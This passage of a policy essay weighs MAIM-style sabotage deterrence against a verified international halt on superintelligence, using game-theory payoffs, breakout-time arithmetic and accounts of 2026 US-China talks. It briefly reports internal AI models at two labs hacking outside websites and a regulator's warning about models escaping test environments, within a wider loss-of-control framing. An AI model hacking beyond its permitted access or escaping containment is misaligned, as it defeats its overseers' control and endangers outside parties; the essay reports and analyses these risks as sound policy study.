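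Rivals could strengthen the deterrent by threatening more than the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to do this, because a delay is a small loss to risk for a chance at world domination. The threat would then extend to targets unrelated to AI, or to general hostilities, and MAIM would become deterrence by punishment. Mazarr's work suggests that credible denial is often more stable. Punishment has to hurt a country badly enough to outweigh everything it hopes to gain from superintelligence, while denial only has to do enough damage to stop the project. Few targets are valuable enough for punishment to work, and a nuclear power might go to war over an attack on any of them.

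Hendrycks and Khoja return to their argument that slowing a rival and steering it towards safer methods is useful even if the rival doesn't stop. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe.

A year's delay could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI safer, but it would be worth much less if both countries spent it fortifying their projects. To steer a rival towards safer methods, a state must also combine its threat of sabotage with a promise not to sabotage projects that use those methods. If Beijing expects Washington to sabotage its AI projects whatever methods they use, it gains nothing by choosing the safer ones.

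### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A saboteur also has to fear retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney consider the biggest reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China would have to consider that possibility before using a cyberattack to disable an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague red line can deter. But if those warnings work, they may also deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

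The United States had a much safer opportunity in the early 1960s, when officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A rival's superintelligence might well frighten a government more than China's bomb frightened the Americans. Still, the episode shows that a state may not act even when it has a strong motive and the means.

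Wildeford and Delaney also think governments would struggle to see AI training as a reason for war, because it is currently a normal, legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre would be an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, and argue that an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. On this view, a state that threatens sabotage is defending itself, so Rehman and colleagues are wrong to call such threats "unilateral and coercive".

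That may be a reasonable moral argument, but the historical comparison is less convincing. Governments accepted the logic of nuclear deterrence after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. There may be no such demonstration of superintelligence until it is too late to sabotage it, so officials would have to risk a war based on a forecast.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM either lacks them or has them only doubtfully.

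| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually, with no obvious line |
| States can see an attack coming | A project may be hidden or hard to assess |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help attackers disguise themselves |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | Nobody knows whether the means to respond would survive |
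| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | Developers could lose control of an AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is pre-emption, not retaliation, which is a good reply to the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike. They add that mutual assured destruction has lasted even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders, have been in doubt. Neither point addresses the possibility that a state will be too afraid of its rival to sabotage it.

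Nuclear deterrence also has a much larger margin for error. If nine in ten of a country's warheads failed, the rest could still destroy dozens of cities. By the earlier calculation, sabotage that missed half of a project's chips would only double the time the project took.

### Would the rival's leaders respond to it?

Deterrence requires leaders to care about the risks, but not to be perfectly rational. Abecassis sees some reason for hope because governments are often risk-averse, and one that was nearly certain to lose a huge investment might hold back even if the expected return favoured going ahead.

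Leaders who think a rival is about to win may press on despite the threat of sabotage, taking risks they would normally refuse. Abecassis adds that governments may let private companies keep pursuing superintelligence because interfering could ruin the country's chance of winning. A foreign power would then have to frighten a government into stopping work that the government had not ordered. Abecassis also doubts that either Washington or Beijing is satisfied enough with the present balance to accept a lasting freeze.

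Iran's response to the war in 2026 suggests that sabotage might not stop a determined state. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported an intelligence assessment that continued American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's terms. American agencies also believed that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. By September, the war was in its seventh month, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a bomb might be growing stronger.

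Iran had less reason to hold back than a state not yet under attack, because it was already suffering much of the harm that a threat would have warned of and had no assurance that restraint would end the strikes. The lesson for MAIM is probably that sabotage works better as a threat than as a continuing campaign, and that if a state has to escalate far, its rival may become less cooperative.

### A one-in-four estimate

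Delaney puts rough probabilities on all this, with the United States leading in AI and China as the saboteur. The first step is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70% likely. If so, there is a 60% chance that China mounts attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is

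0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%.

The 70% allows for the chance that Chinese officials will not take such futuristic dangers seriously. Delaney thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but that a government would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. The last figure reflects a belief that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that the United States would badly want to avoid a major war.

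Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months. Six months is a low bar for a strategy meant to hold off superintelligence for years. The number also does not quite match the description. The second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that this delay happens and the United States then backs down. That leaves a 17% chance that China delays the American project by at least six months and the United States does not back down.

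The calculation also omits the possibility that Washington would foresee the attacks and decide not to race. China would then have nothing to sabotage, and the second step would never happen. Delaney mentions this possibility but gives it no probability of its own, though it is what deterrence is meant to achieve.

Delaney treats the steps as "largely independent", but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying the probabilities of connected steps is still valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, which is how Delaney defines them. But suppose the last 60% is a guess about American resolve in general. If China can partly tell whether the United States would back down, it will attack more often when it expects the United States to do so. In the second row of the table, China attacks 80% of the time when the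 United States would back down and 30% when it would not, which keeps the overall chance of an attack at 60%.

| Assumption | Chance of all three steps |
|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 25% |
| China partly foresees the American response | 34% |
| China foresees it perfectly | 42% |
| Attacks anger Americans, and only 40% lead the United States to back down | 17% |
| All three of Delaney's figures are ten points lower | 15% |
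| All three are ten points higher | 39% |

The result is therefore quite sensitive to how the steps are connected and, about equally, to small changes in the guesses. The chance stays below one half in all of these versions.

### Do states already behave this way?

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM today's default regime. If that were so, one would expect governments to be threatening the leading AI projects, or at least preparing their rivals for the idea, but there is little public sign of this.

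The clearest case of a state attacking data centres is Iran's attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. Kahn reported that the Iranian news agency Fars linked the strike in Bahrain to the support such centres give the enemy's military and intelligence work, a motive unrelated to superintelligence. The American military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work.

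Iran also threatened data centres elsewhere in the region, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. These threats, too, were part of a war already under way. In response to the strikes, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. If governments respond to attacks in this way, it will be hard to persuade them to keep their largest AI projects vulnerable.

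Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have threatened the other's data centres to prevent superintelligence. Russia has been silent too, which is perhaps stronger evidence that fear of a rival's AI is not yet enough to produce open threats. The op-ed in Time predicted that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, would threaten sabotage if the United States came close to it. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means.

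In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Like a maiming attack, American controls on advanced chips can slow a rival down, but they do so by withholding something it wants to buy rather than damaging something it already has. The controls also apply whether or not China starts an intelligence recursion, so they give it no particular reason to avoid one.

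The lack of threats does not refute the prediction that states would eventually resort to sabotage, because no developer has reported starting a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect national security officials to become more alarmed as they grasp what it could do. However, deterrence has to influence a government before it commits to a project, and a government that has never heard a threat may not expect sabotage until its data centres are attacked.

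## Would states agree to a halt and keep to it?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would agree to a halt and keep to it, because armed forces want capabilities that a moratorium would ban, such as hacking. They also call a treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They expect some states to break the agreement unless someone threatens force.

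These objections involve two motives, desire and fear, which need different remedies. A government that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped, so inspections would restrain it only if getting caught would harm its interests. Inspections could reassure a government that races out of fear, which would rather stop if it could be confident that its rival had stopped too.

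Biological weapons are a useful precedent. The United States gave them up in 1969, after developing them for more than twenty years, and a 1972 convention banned them worldwide but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A treaty without inspections did fail, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would predict, but the United States kept to it without proof that the Soviet Union was doing the same. It probably helped that American leaders thought their nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. They may not think they can do without superintelligence.

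### Two games

Game theory offers a simple way to compare the two motives. Suppose two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to hold back or race. The table shows one state's payoff for each outcome under two opinions about how good it would be to race alone. Higher numbers mark outcomes the state prefers.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
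| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

If a state gets 5 by racing alone, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure Root found in the simplest model of American and Chinese sabotage.

If the payoff from racing alone is only 3, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back and race if it expects its rival to race. In this trust dilemma, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and the states may end up racing, the worse outcome, only because neither trusts the other enough.

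How much confidence would a state need? Let q be the chance it gives to its rival holding back. On average, holding back pays 4q and racing pays 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better if

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), which means q > 2/3.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5, the same comparison requires q to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. A halt would then require changing the payoffs, because no amount of trust would be enough.

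### What sabotage or inspection would change

Sabotage is one candidate. Suppose that a state which is holding back attacks a lone racer's project and stops it with probability s. The racer then gets 1, because it has wasted its effort, and the state that held back gets 3. If success alone is worth 5, racing against a restrained rival now pays 5(1 − s) + s, or 5 − 4s. That is less than the 4 from joint restraint once s is above 1/4, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. A state that holds back against a racer also gets 3s on average instead of nothing, which makes trust less risky. The confidence it needs is

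(2 − 3s) / (1 + s).

| Chance that sabotage stops a lone racer | Confidence needed if success alone pays 3 | Confidence needed if success alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Impossible |
| 30% | 41% | 85% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |

If sabotage works more than two-thirds of the time, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

Inspections can have a similar effect without an attack. Suppose inspectors discover a lone racer with probability d, early enough for its rival to restart its own project on level terms. Both states then get 2, as in any race. If a state that succeeds alone gets 5, cheating becomes worse than joint restraint once d is above 1/3. With an 80% chance of discovery, a state would need to be only 22% confident that its rival will comply for restraint to be the better choice. In this example, a treaty with good inspections could survive without the threat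 of force, but a rival that discovered the cheating too late to catch up would get much less than 2.

The example leaves out the risk of escalation, which could reverse the result. When s is 1/2, a saboteur gains 1.5 on average compared with letting the racer win. If a war would reduce its payoff by 50, a 3% chance that the attack leads to war would cancel the gain. A racer that understood this might not believe the threat, and the states would be back in the original prisoner's dilemma. But the racer would suffer in a war too, so the same danger might persuade it to stop.

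The numbers are also invented, and the example treats the two states as identical. The United States has more computing power than China, and a country that expects to win a race has less to gain from halting it. Real governments choose repeatedly, misjudge each other and have to control companies with their own reasons to race. The example is mainly useful for showing which beliefs matter, above all how a government values succeeding alone.

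### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which predates MAIM by three months, makes the fullest argument that states are in a trust dilemma. It grants two assumptions that people use to justify a crash programme: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It then argues that a government with these beliefs should want to avoid a race.

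A state racing to build superintelligence would first have to avoid a war with rivals, who would want to stop the project, as proponents of MAIM also assume. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such a war. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might not attack because it hoped to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

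A project that survived this far could still escape its owner's control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that the first assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, makes it more likely. Rivals could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual, so a decisive advantage would require extremely fast progress. Such fast progress would also leave researchers less time to work out how to control each new system.

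Even a controlled superintelligence might destroy the political system that produced it. The few people who controlled it, whether in a company or a government, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a coup would become much easier. A country that won the race in order to protect democracy could therefore lose its own democracy. This is a serious objection to racing for citizens, but perhaps less so for the leaders who would decide, since some of them might expect to control the superintelligence themselves.

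Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numerical payoffs. Read in the order that fits their text, a state gets 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. That is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

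Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In this example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of disaster, and stopping a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would build. To prefer stopping, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back. This is still a trust dilemma, but it requires eight times as much confidence as the one in their table of payoffs.

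The example omits the risk that China attacks the American project. If a war would be as bad as losing control, and building carried a 12% chance of one, the total chance of disaster from building would be

1 − 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 21%,

and the government should stop. The case for a trust dilemma may therefore depend quite heavily on the threat of attack that MAIM tries to organise. Katzke and Futerman themselves suggest that fear of such a conflict could be enough to enforce a treaty.

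Two November 2026 articles on the national security law site Just Security reach a similar conclusion. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that developers can work under limits that outsiders can verify and audit. In a trust dilemma, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back, a condition that Wagman (2026) also stresses in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. The argument needs both articles because audits could give each state reason to expect the other's restraint.

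Inspections could also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for a technology that is used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. That describes AI in general, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all AI would probably fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence because no economy depends on it yet and a project would need exceptionally large data centres. The point about the economy is convincing, but the one about data centres is weaker, since the largest ones also serve ordinary customers and a halt would restrict some general-purpose models that companies want to sell and that fall far short of superintelligence.

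### Do leaders fear losing control?

A government's choice depends on the danger it perceives, even if that perception is wrong. RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race reflects this by comparing the perceived benefits of arriving first with the perceived risks. If leaders think loss of control is science fiction, one of the three parts of Katzke and Futerman's argument won't persuade them.

When both sides see very little chance of doom, they may prefer racing together to pausing together, as the post's author notes in the comments on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. Game theorists call this deadlock. Suppose two evenly matched governments each value winning at 10, losing at −8 and a joint pause at 0. Each then expects a gain of 1 from a race and has no reason to negotiate. If losing control is worth −100, a 1% chance of it in a race is enough to cancel that gain. A government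 can therefore prefer a pause without sharing the most alarming forecasts, as long as it takes the possibility of losing control seriously.

Chinese leaders have given some sign that they worry about the dangers of AI. President Xi Jinping said at the launch of an international AI organisation that AI must always remain under human control, and he repeated the point to President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Earlier in the autumn, China's state security minister warned that American AI endangered Chinese infrastructure, and its internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from test environments (Gunitsky, 2026, *We're all going to die?*).

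The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gives a plausible reason for Beijing to worry about losing control of AI. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about its own developers. But it notes that Chinese officials and experts use "loss of control" in several senses. The Chinese government would also benefit from warnings about American models because Chinese companies compete with them.

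American officials have spoken about the dangers of AI mostly as a reason to stay ahead. In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had harmful elements requiring careful management, but he opposed global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That lead would do little to reassure someone who believed that an American superintelligence might escape American control.

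Leaders could change their minds, but expert forecasts may not persuade them. Gunitsky points out that estimates of the chance of human extinction express personal confidence rather than measured odds, because there are no past cases to count. A president who dislikes a forecast of 20% can easily find an adviser who estimates 1%.

### Would a lone winner be safe?

The other main argument for the trust dilemma is that a state racing alone would provoke its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they merely believed that American AI severely threatened them, even if superintelligence could never let one state dominate the others. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

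How much this danger should deter a state from racing depends on how likely an attack is and how well it would work. Delaney's rough figures imply a 42% chance that China would delay an American project by six months. An ambitious government might accept that risk. The claim that nobody can win alone therefore seems too strong, though the danger of trying is well supported.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to one another's nuclear weapons. If the same is true of superintelligence, the winner of a race would gain less and the loser would be safer. In the earlier example, suppose that racing alone pays 3 and holding back against a racer pays 1.5 instead of 0. The confidence a state needs before it holds back would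 then fall from two-thirds to one-third. A halt would therefore be easier to agree on, but states would have one less reason to want it.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. If so, developing AGI faster could improve stability, and a halt might do harm by prolonging the uncertainty, perhaps for decades. But a halt with inspections would also reduce uncertainty, since each government would know more about what its rival was building. Kreps's argument is therefore a better objection to a slow, secretive race than to a halt that states can verify.

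### Cheating in secret and leaving openly

A state that had signed a halt could be tempted to continue in secret, because its rivals would hold back while it advanced. Throughout its breakout time, it would need to hide either a large stock of chips or a breakthrough that made a small stock sufficient. If inspectors discovered the project a week before completion, it would be too late for a rival that needed two years to catch up.

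Open withdrawal at least gives a warning. In the example, a state that announces its departure can expect its rival to start racing too, so its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. It would have no reason to leave unless something had changed. A new government might think the danger exaggerated, or an existing one might become convinced that its rival was cheating. A country might also have built up enough of an advantage in chips or talent to expect to win an open race.

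North Korea's nuclear program shows that advance warning does not always lead other governments to stop a state that leaves a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three and a half years to prevent the test but did not. They had good reason to be cautious, since North Korea could have devastated Seoul with conventional artillery, but a state leaving an AI treaty might be just as dangerous to confront.

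The chips a great power holds legally could matter much more than the ones it can hide, because a state that left the agreement might also need far less time than one that cheated in secret. If it left with a million H100s from its registered data centres and ran them at half their maximum speed, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days and 10²⁸ FLOP in about eight months. A state using 10,000 hidden chips would take almost eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

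MIRI's draft would make a departing state hand over or destroy its large clusters. A small country might comply. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so after deciding to leave, and the other members could not force either one without risking a war. It may be more realistic to rely on both countries keeping large stocks of chips, since neither could gain much by leaving first if the other noticed within days and restarted its own projects. But a false rumour that one country had resumed development could then start the race that both were trying to avoid.

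To lengthen the breakout time, members could reduce their stocks of chips, let old chips wear out or keep different countries' chips in shared facilities. These measures would make leaving the agreement suddenly less useful, but they would also make ordinary AI more expensive and governments more dependent on one another. States that needed a halt because they distrusted each other might find such terms the hardest to accept.

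### Calls to slow down

Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than technology. Public support for restraint has grown since they wrote, but much of it is for something milder than a halt.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement showed that support for a ban extended beyond a few specialists, but it did not commit any government to one or discuss how much computation to allow or who would carry out inspections.

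The statements of 2026 asked for less than earlier ones, although they came from people with more power over AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the letter did not define how to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Dario Amodei made a similar call in a September essay. According to Ferguson (2026) in *AIpocalypse Now*, Amodei wanted outside evaluators placed inside the leading companies, common safety standards for companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

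Pacing development means reaching dangerous systems later, with more time to prepare. A halt would forbid developers from building them until there were good grounds for lifting the ban. Amodei's proposals might be useful steps towards a halt, since placing evaluators inside companies would give governments experience of inspection, but they would also be useful to people who think a halt is unnecessary. Rival company leaders endorsed the call, but in doing so they did not agree to stop short of superintelligence.

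The companies also did little by themselves. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. The Center for American Progress points out that neither imposed a formal pause, although both said they favoured some form of coordination. Anthropic wanted a lawful mechanism that outsiders could verify. This behaviour is consistent with a trust dilemma, in which each company is willing to slow down if the others do, but also with companies wanting credit for caution without making the sacrifices it requires.

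In remarks quoted by Ferguson, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, accused Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of wanting to form a cartel and use evaluators to police competitors. Sacks argued that they could slow down whenever they liked, without demanding new regulations in return. His suspicion about their motives is hard to test, but he ignores the problem of competition when he suggests that companies could simply slow down.

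### What governments have agreed

Bessent rejected a pause before American and Chinese officials met in September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to the Center for American Progress, a Chinese offer to pause could change American policy if he meant this literally, but Chinese refusal might also be an excuse for a government that wanted to race anyway. The first reading corresponds to the trust dilemma and the second to the prisoner's dilemma, and it would take a credible Chinese offer to find out which is right.

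Neither side made such an offer in public. Before the talks, Beijing's signals were about the terms of discussion. The state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress considered the first condition a sensible starting point and thought the United States had largely met the second. It urged the governments to set up an emergency line, define a genuine threat, form a working group on pacing, publish safety research and issue a joint statement.

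In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised against seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms. They preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, with neither country's actions depending on concessions from the other. They noted that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had gone badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

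The results were closer to this modest plan. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit a few days later produced the incident channel but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help contain disputes.

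In Shenzhen the leaders went slightly further. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. This would limit how armed forces use AI but would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The agreement resembles a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither country's policy in that case depended on the other's, because each already thought restraint was in its own interest. A halt would be much harder to agree on, because each side would give up something it might otherwise want, on condition that the other did the same.

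Friendly summits have not ended the wider rivalry either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm exchanges between the leaders alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. That same week, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. The United States may see this as leverage, but China could take it as a sign that any limit on AI would be another way to keep it behind.

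In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. In the example, both states get 4 from joint restraint, but a halt that preserved an American lead might be worth only 2 or 3 to China. China would then need a higher chance of American restraint before it accepted, or it might prefer to race. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept a mutual deal. Such pressure could make refusal worse for China, but the treaty would also have to leave China in a tolerable position after signing, or China would have a reason to cheat.

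Britain has proposed bringing in more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could help build the institutions a halt would need. Burnham also warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is the danger that MAIM's main red line addresses. But the compact was still a proposal in early December 2026, and it did not include a ban on superintelligence. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes it doubtful that the United States would accept strong terms.

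As of early December, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly offered to stop at a stated limit, even on condition that the other did. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might grow dramatically as AI transforms the world. The incidents of July 2026 moved company leaders and prompted officials to talk, and a worse incident might move governments further. But MIRI expected its agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, so governments that waited for a disaster might have to negotiate while the most dangerous projects were already under way.

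## Which strategy is more likely to lead to war?

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should normally prefer a deal that gives much the same result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach that deal. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and may gain by bluffing about them. States also face commitment problems, because no higher authority can make them keep a bargain once it stops suiting them.

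### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state would rather not fight while it is still vulnerable, so it might promise to treat its declining rival well later. But nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may therefore choose to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

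In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance later, c is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ is the weight that both states give to next year compared with this year. Take a δ of 0.9 and even odds of winning a war today. Permanent control of everything in dispute is then worth ten times as much as control for this year alone. The table shows how costly a war the declining state would accept, as a share of that total.

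| Rising state's chance of winning a war next year | Highest cost at which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 55% | Attacking never pays |
| 56% | 4% of everything in dispute |
| 58% | 22% |
| 60% or more | 40% |

The last figure is the maximum because the declining state cannot lose more than everything. A fairly small shift in power can therefore make war look worthwhile. Losses from a nuclear war would exceed 40% of the stakes in almost any dispute, so the danger is attacks that seem unlikely to lead to one. Suppose a strike on a data centre has an even chance of stopping a project for good, and a one in twenty chance of starting a war with losses five times as large as everything in dispute. The expected loss from war is 25% of the stakes, which a frightened government might accept.

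A project close to superintelligence could shift power faster than any of the changes Taylor studied. Its owner might promise to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, but nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning here and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. Strictly, an attack is pre-emptive if the attacker expects its enemy to strike very soon, and preventive if the attacker would rather fight now than later. Powell (2006) showed that much the same mechanism operates in both.

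A state that is ahead may feel the same temptation if its lead is shrinking. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that the US government rehearse deciding whether and how to keep China from building AGI. He wants officials to consider strikes on Chinese data centres among the options.

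States with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, have fewer alternatives to force. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a state might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This would be a desperate choice, since Russia would be attacking a nuclear power. But if the argument is right, perfect security at American AI companies would make Russia more dangerous, because it would remove the milder options.

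### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

Fearon doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify an attack. In an essay for Perry World House, he argues that destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or even inside the attacker's country.

Russia's response to American missile defences fits this view, because Russia built new weapons and did not attack. Fearon thinks worries about those defences helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range, self-steering nuclear-armed torpedo. But missile defences took decades to develop, and a fast intelligence recursion might not leave a rival time to rearm.

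If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the race to superintelligence would still be safe from conquest, and a war to stop its rival would usually do far more harm than it prevented. Fearon takes no position on loss of control. A government that feared a rogue AI would still have a motive to attack, even if it had nuclear weapons.

Leaders might also attack because they wrongly believe they are about to lose everything. Karl Mueller, in the same Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. Import AI, a newsletter, similarly concludes from RAND research on preventive attack that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

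In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND sees no sign so far that either Washington or Beijing thinks a decisive defeat is approaching. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one state could dominate the others. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first and then copy the technology. This lack of alarm is a problem for supporters of both strategies, who need governments to take superintelligence seriously. But a government that accepts their warnings has more reason to attack as well as more reason to negotiate.

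### How sabotage could become a war

A maiming attack would probably lead to war only through a series of deliberate choices. According to Mueller, there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But leaders can choose to escalate because of a misunderstanding, and sabotage is easy to misunderstand.

The victim may not know what the attacker wants. Malware that is spying on a data centre can look much like malware that is about to disable it, and a data centre that trains AI may also run military systems. American officials might mistake an attempt to slow a training run for one to blind their armed forces before an invasion of Taiwan.

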